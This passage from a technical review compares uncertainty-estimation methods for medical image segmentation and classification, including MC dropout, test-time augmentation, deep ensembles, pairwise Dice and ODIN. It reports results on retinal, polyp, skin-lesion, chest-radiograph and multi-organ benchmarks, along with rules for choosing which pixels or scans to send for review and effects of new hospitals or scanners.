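| DRIVE, retinal vessels | 16 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| FIVES, retinal vessels | 520 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Kvasir-SEG, polyps | 650 | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |
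| ISIC 2018, skin lesions | 1,686 | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |

Going from 6 to 50 passes raised dropout's AUC by between 0.018 and 0.037, but dropout matched TTA only on retinal vessels. A clinic that can run 50 passes therefore has less reason to prefer TTA than one that can run only six.

The position of the dropout layers also mattered. Dropout only near the output did worse than dropout in several layers in every comparison, while dropout only in the deepest layers often did better. Most of the retinal benchmark's dropout settings resemble the weakest of these arrangements, dropout only near the output. TTA still led in all 72 comparisons that varied the position, by 0.075 on average.

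DRIVE most resembles a small clinical dataset, with 16 images for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. When Maganti and Gowda retrained the networks from different random starting points, TTA led in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the lead was statistically significant in 10. The lead averaged 0.009 and ranged from −0.004 to 0.020. The main experiment had found a lead of 0.016 to 0.019 on DRIVE, near the top of that range. Its confidence intervals accounted for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. A team with a similar amount of data could easily pick the wrong method after training each network once.

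Of the methods in the table, the ensemble had the lowest AUC on DRIVE and the highest on the other three datasets, although its lead over TTA on polyps was not significant. With only 16 training images on DRIVE, the ensemble's five networks may have learned too little for their disagreement to be informative, as Fellaji and Pennerath saw with small subsets of everyday photographs. But the main experiments used different network designs on DRIVE and FIVES, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

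### From a score to a review decision

A reviewer can check only some of the pixels in an image. In April 2026, Maganti compared three ways to choose them on DRIVE. One applied the same uncertainty cutoff to every image, and another selected a fixed share of the most uncertain pixels in each image. The third multiplied the uncertainty u by a factor that depends on the average probability p:

s = u(1 − c), with c = 2|p − 0.5|

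Suppose two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, but one has a vessel probability of 0.52 and the other 0.92. Their scores are 0.048 and 0.008, so the reviewer sees the borderline pixel first.

The choice of rule had a large effect. With a review budget of 10% of pixels, MC dropout lowered the error rate among the accepted pixels by 15% using a single cutoff and by 39% using the weighted score, close to the 43% for TTA with that score. The factor 1 − c measures how close the predicted probability is to 0.5, so most of dropout's improvement came from information already in that probability. Maganti did not test that factor alone. The study lists the ordinary single pass with an error-detection AUC of 0.5, as if it had no uncertainty score.

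This weakens the study's main comparison between TTA and 30 dropout passes (0.881 against 0.722). The dropout figure is also unstable. In a separate test of how many passes to use, the same paper reports 0.838 for 30 passes, with a higher Dice score, so the two results probably come from different trained networks. TTA's lead could therefore be nearer 0.04 than 0.16. The error-detection AUC also varied in fivefold cross-validation on the 20 development images, from 0.71 to 0.83.

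Maganti and Gowda later ranked the ordinary probabilities alongside the other methods. In four of their nine settings, whether TTA or the ordinary probabilities ranked higher depended on whether the measure was error-detection AUC or the share of errors found when a reviewer checks 20% of the pixels. The results also depended on the unit of review. For polyps, the same dropout scores located 46% of the errors when the reviewer checked fixed square blocks and 80% when the reviewer checked small patches selected another way. On DRIVE, changing the unit changed which method came first in 63% of the settings tested.

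They also trained a small model on validation images to predict errors from the uncertainty, the probability and the surrounding pixels. At a 20% review budget, it found more errors than the plain uncertainty score in 16 of 18 cases. For dropout on polyps, the share of errors found rose from 58% to 87%. On DRIVE, however, the model had only four images to learn from. These contain a few million pixels, but four eyes cannot represent the variety of patients a clinic sees.

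### Does the 2022 result still hold?

The 2022 result mostly holds for MC dropout in classification. In the retinal benchmark, dropout beat softmax confidence in one of nine settings, although the frozen features put dropout at a disadvantage. The chest radiograph study by Hauke and colleagues found a small benefit, but only when it added the dropout spread to the single-pass score rather than using the spread alone.

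TTA is the main addition since 2022, and how well it works depends on the task. In segmentation, a flip or a quarter turn keeps every pixel and its correct label. Errors also concentrate along edges and thin structures, where a network's answer is most likely to depend on orientation. When Maganti and Gowda checked this on DRIVE with labels from another observer, TTA and dropout did about equally well over the whole image, but TTA remained better on thin vessels, by about 0.07. A classifier gives one answer for the whole photograph, and altering the photograph can change that answer for reasons unrelated to the disease. Better results for TTA in segmentation are therefore weak evidence that it will find wrong diagnoses.

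### Finding whole scans that went wrong

Pixel scores show a reviewer where to look within a scan, but a department with hundreds of scans also needs to know which scans to check. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, by Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, tested methods for identifying scans with failed segmentations. The scans covered brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and the lungs of patients with Covid-19. They defined the risk of each segmentation as one minus its Dice score.

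Averaging the entropy of all pixels to get one score per scan can make a large organ with a long outline look more uncertain than a small one, even if both outlines are correct, because pixels along an outline are usually uncertain. Pairwise Dice avoids this by comparing complete outlines. With five networks, the confidence is the average Dice score of the ten possible pairs of outlines. A low value means that the networks produced different outlines.

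Pairwise Dice with an ensemble of five ranked first overall. Pairwise Dice with MC dropout, usually using only ten passes, was a close second. On the kidney and Covid-19 scans, the ensemble lowered the AURC by more than 0.1 compared with the average entropy of a single network. This is like raising the average Dice score of the accepted scans by 0.1, though some of the improvement came from the ensemble's better outlines. The ranking was similar when Zenk and colleagues measured risk by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice. They did not test TTA.

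MC dropout therefore did well here after weak results on retinal photographs, with dropout in five levels of the network and a score suited to the task. Methods that had to learn from errors again had trouble with small datasets. Models trained to predict the Dice score from the uncertainty map helped on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate dataset, which had only 26 training scans. Pairwise Dice needs no such training, but it misses mistakes that the networks share. In one kidney scan, all five networks made the same mistake on tissue outside the kidneys, so pairwise Dice did not flag it.

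### New diseases, hospitals and scanners

Scans may change in ways that the training data did not cover, and methods that recognise unfamiliar everyday photographs may not recognise unfamiliar medical images. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with chest radiographs. They trained one network to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and then showed it radiographs with fractures. A second network learned to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lung, and its unfamiliar images showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar radiographs:

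| Score | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| MC dropout | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Distance in feature space | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.841 | 0.862 |

On everyday photographs, distance in feature space was the best single-network score, with an AUC of 0.984 for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. On radiographs it was close to chance, probably because the network's features for unfamiliar and familiar images overlapped heavily. The second network's softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.458, which means it tended to be higher for diseases absent from the training data than for those included in it.

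ODIN, a deterministic method, did best on both tasks. It changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident, then uses the network's confidence in the altered image as the score. Familiar images should gain more confidence than unfamiliar ones. The change pushed almost all predictions to very high confidence, so Berger and colleagues had to spread the values out to make a sensible cutoff possible.

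These radiographs all came from one collection, so the test covered new diseases but not new hospitals or scanners. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues proposed a test of new hospitals and scanners for tissue slides in 2023, and *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) follows it. It uses 50 lymph node slides from five Dutch centres. Three centres with the same make of scanner form the familiar group, and the two centres with other scanners form the unfamiliar one. The test is demanding, but hospital and scanner change together, so either could cause a fall in performance. Holding out one of the three centres that share a make of scanner would better isolate the hospital's effect. In later conformal experiments by Mehrtens and colleagues, coverage missed its target at two clinics that had contributed no training data.

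The benchmark of whole-scan failures included heart scans from three unseen scanner vendors, and prostate and Covid-19 scans from unseen hospitals. Segmentation quality fell on average, but the models still segmented many scans from new sources well. A score based on distance from the training features was the best at detecting scans from a new source on most datasets, but it was not among the best at detecting poor segmentations. If a hospital referred every unfamiliar scan to clinicians, many of those scans would need no correction.

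Maganti found that error ranking can remain nearly as good after a change of hospital. A network trained on DRIVE lost about 0.065 in Dice score on two other collections of retinal photographs, one of them from children, but its error-detection AUC only fell from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. The accepted predictions can still be less safe than before, because if errors become more common, more of them will usually pass the same cutoff even when the ranking is equally good.

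The ranking was less reliable when Maganti added mild noise and blur to the images. The error-detection AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.648, and reviewing the most uncertain pixels reduced the error rate by only 8%, compared with 46% on clean images.

In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) propose a simple baseline for such changes. It uses fixed mathematical filters, called wavelets, to extract image features, then passes these features to a small probabilistic model. Because the filters are not learned, they cannot overfit the training hospital's images. The researchers report sensible uncertainty estimates on medical images from other institutions.

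Review rules also need testing at the new site. Maganti and Gowda transferred the small models that predict errors between datasets or network designs. In 9 of 18 cases, the transferred model did significantly worse than one fitted to validation images from the new setting, and in 4 it did significantly better.
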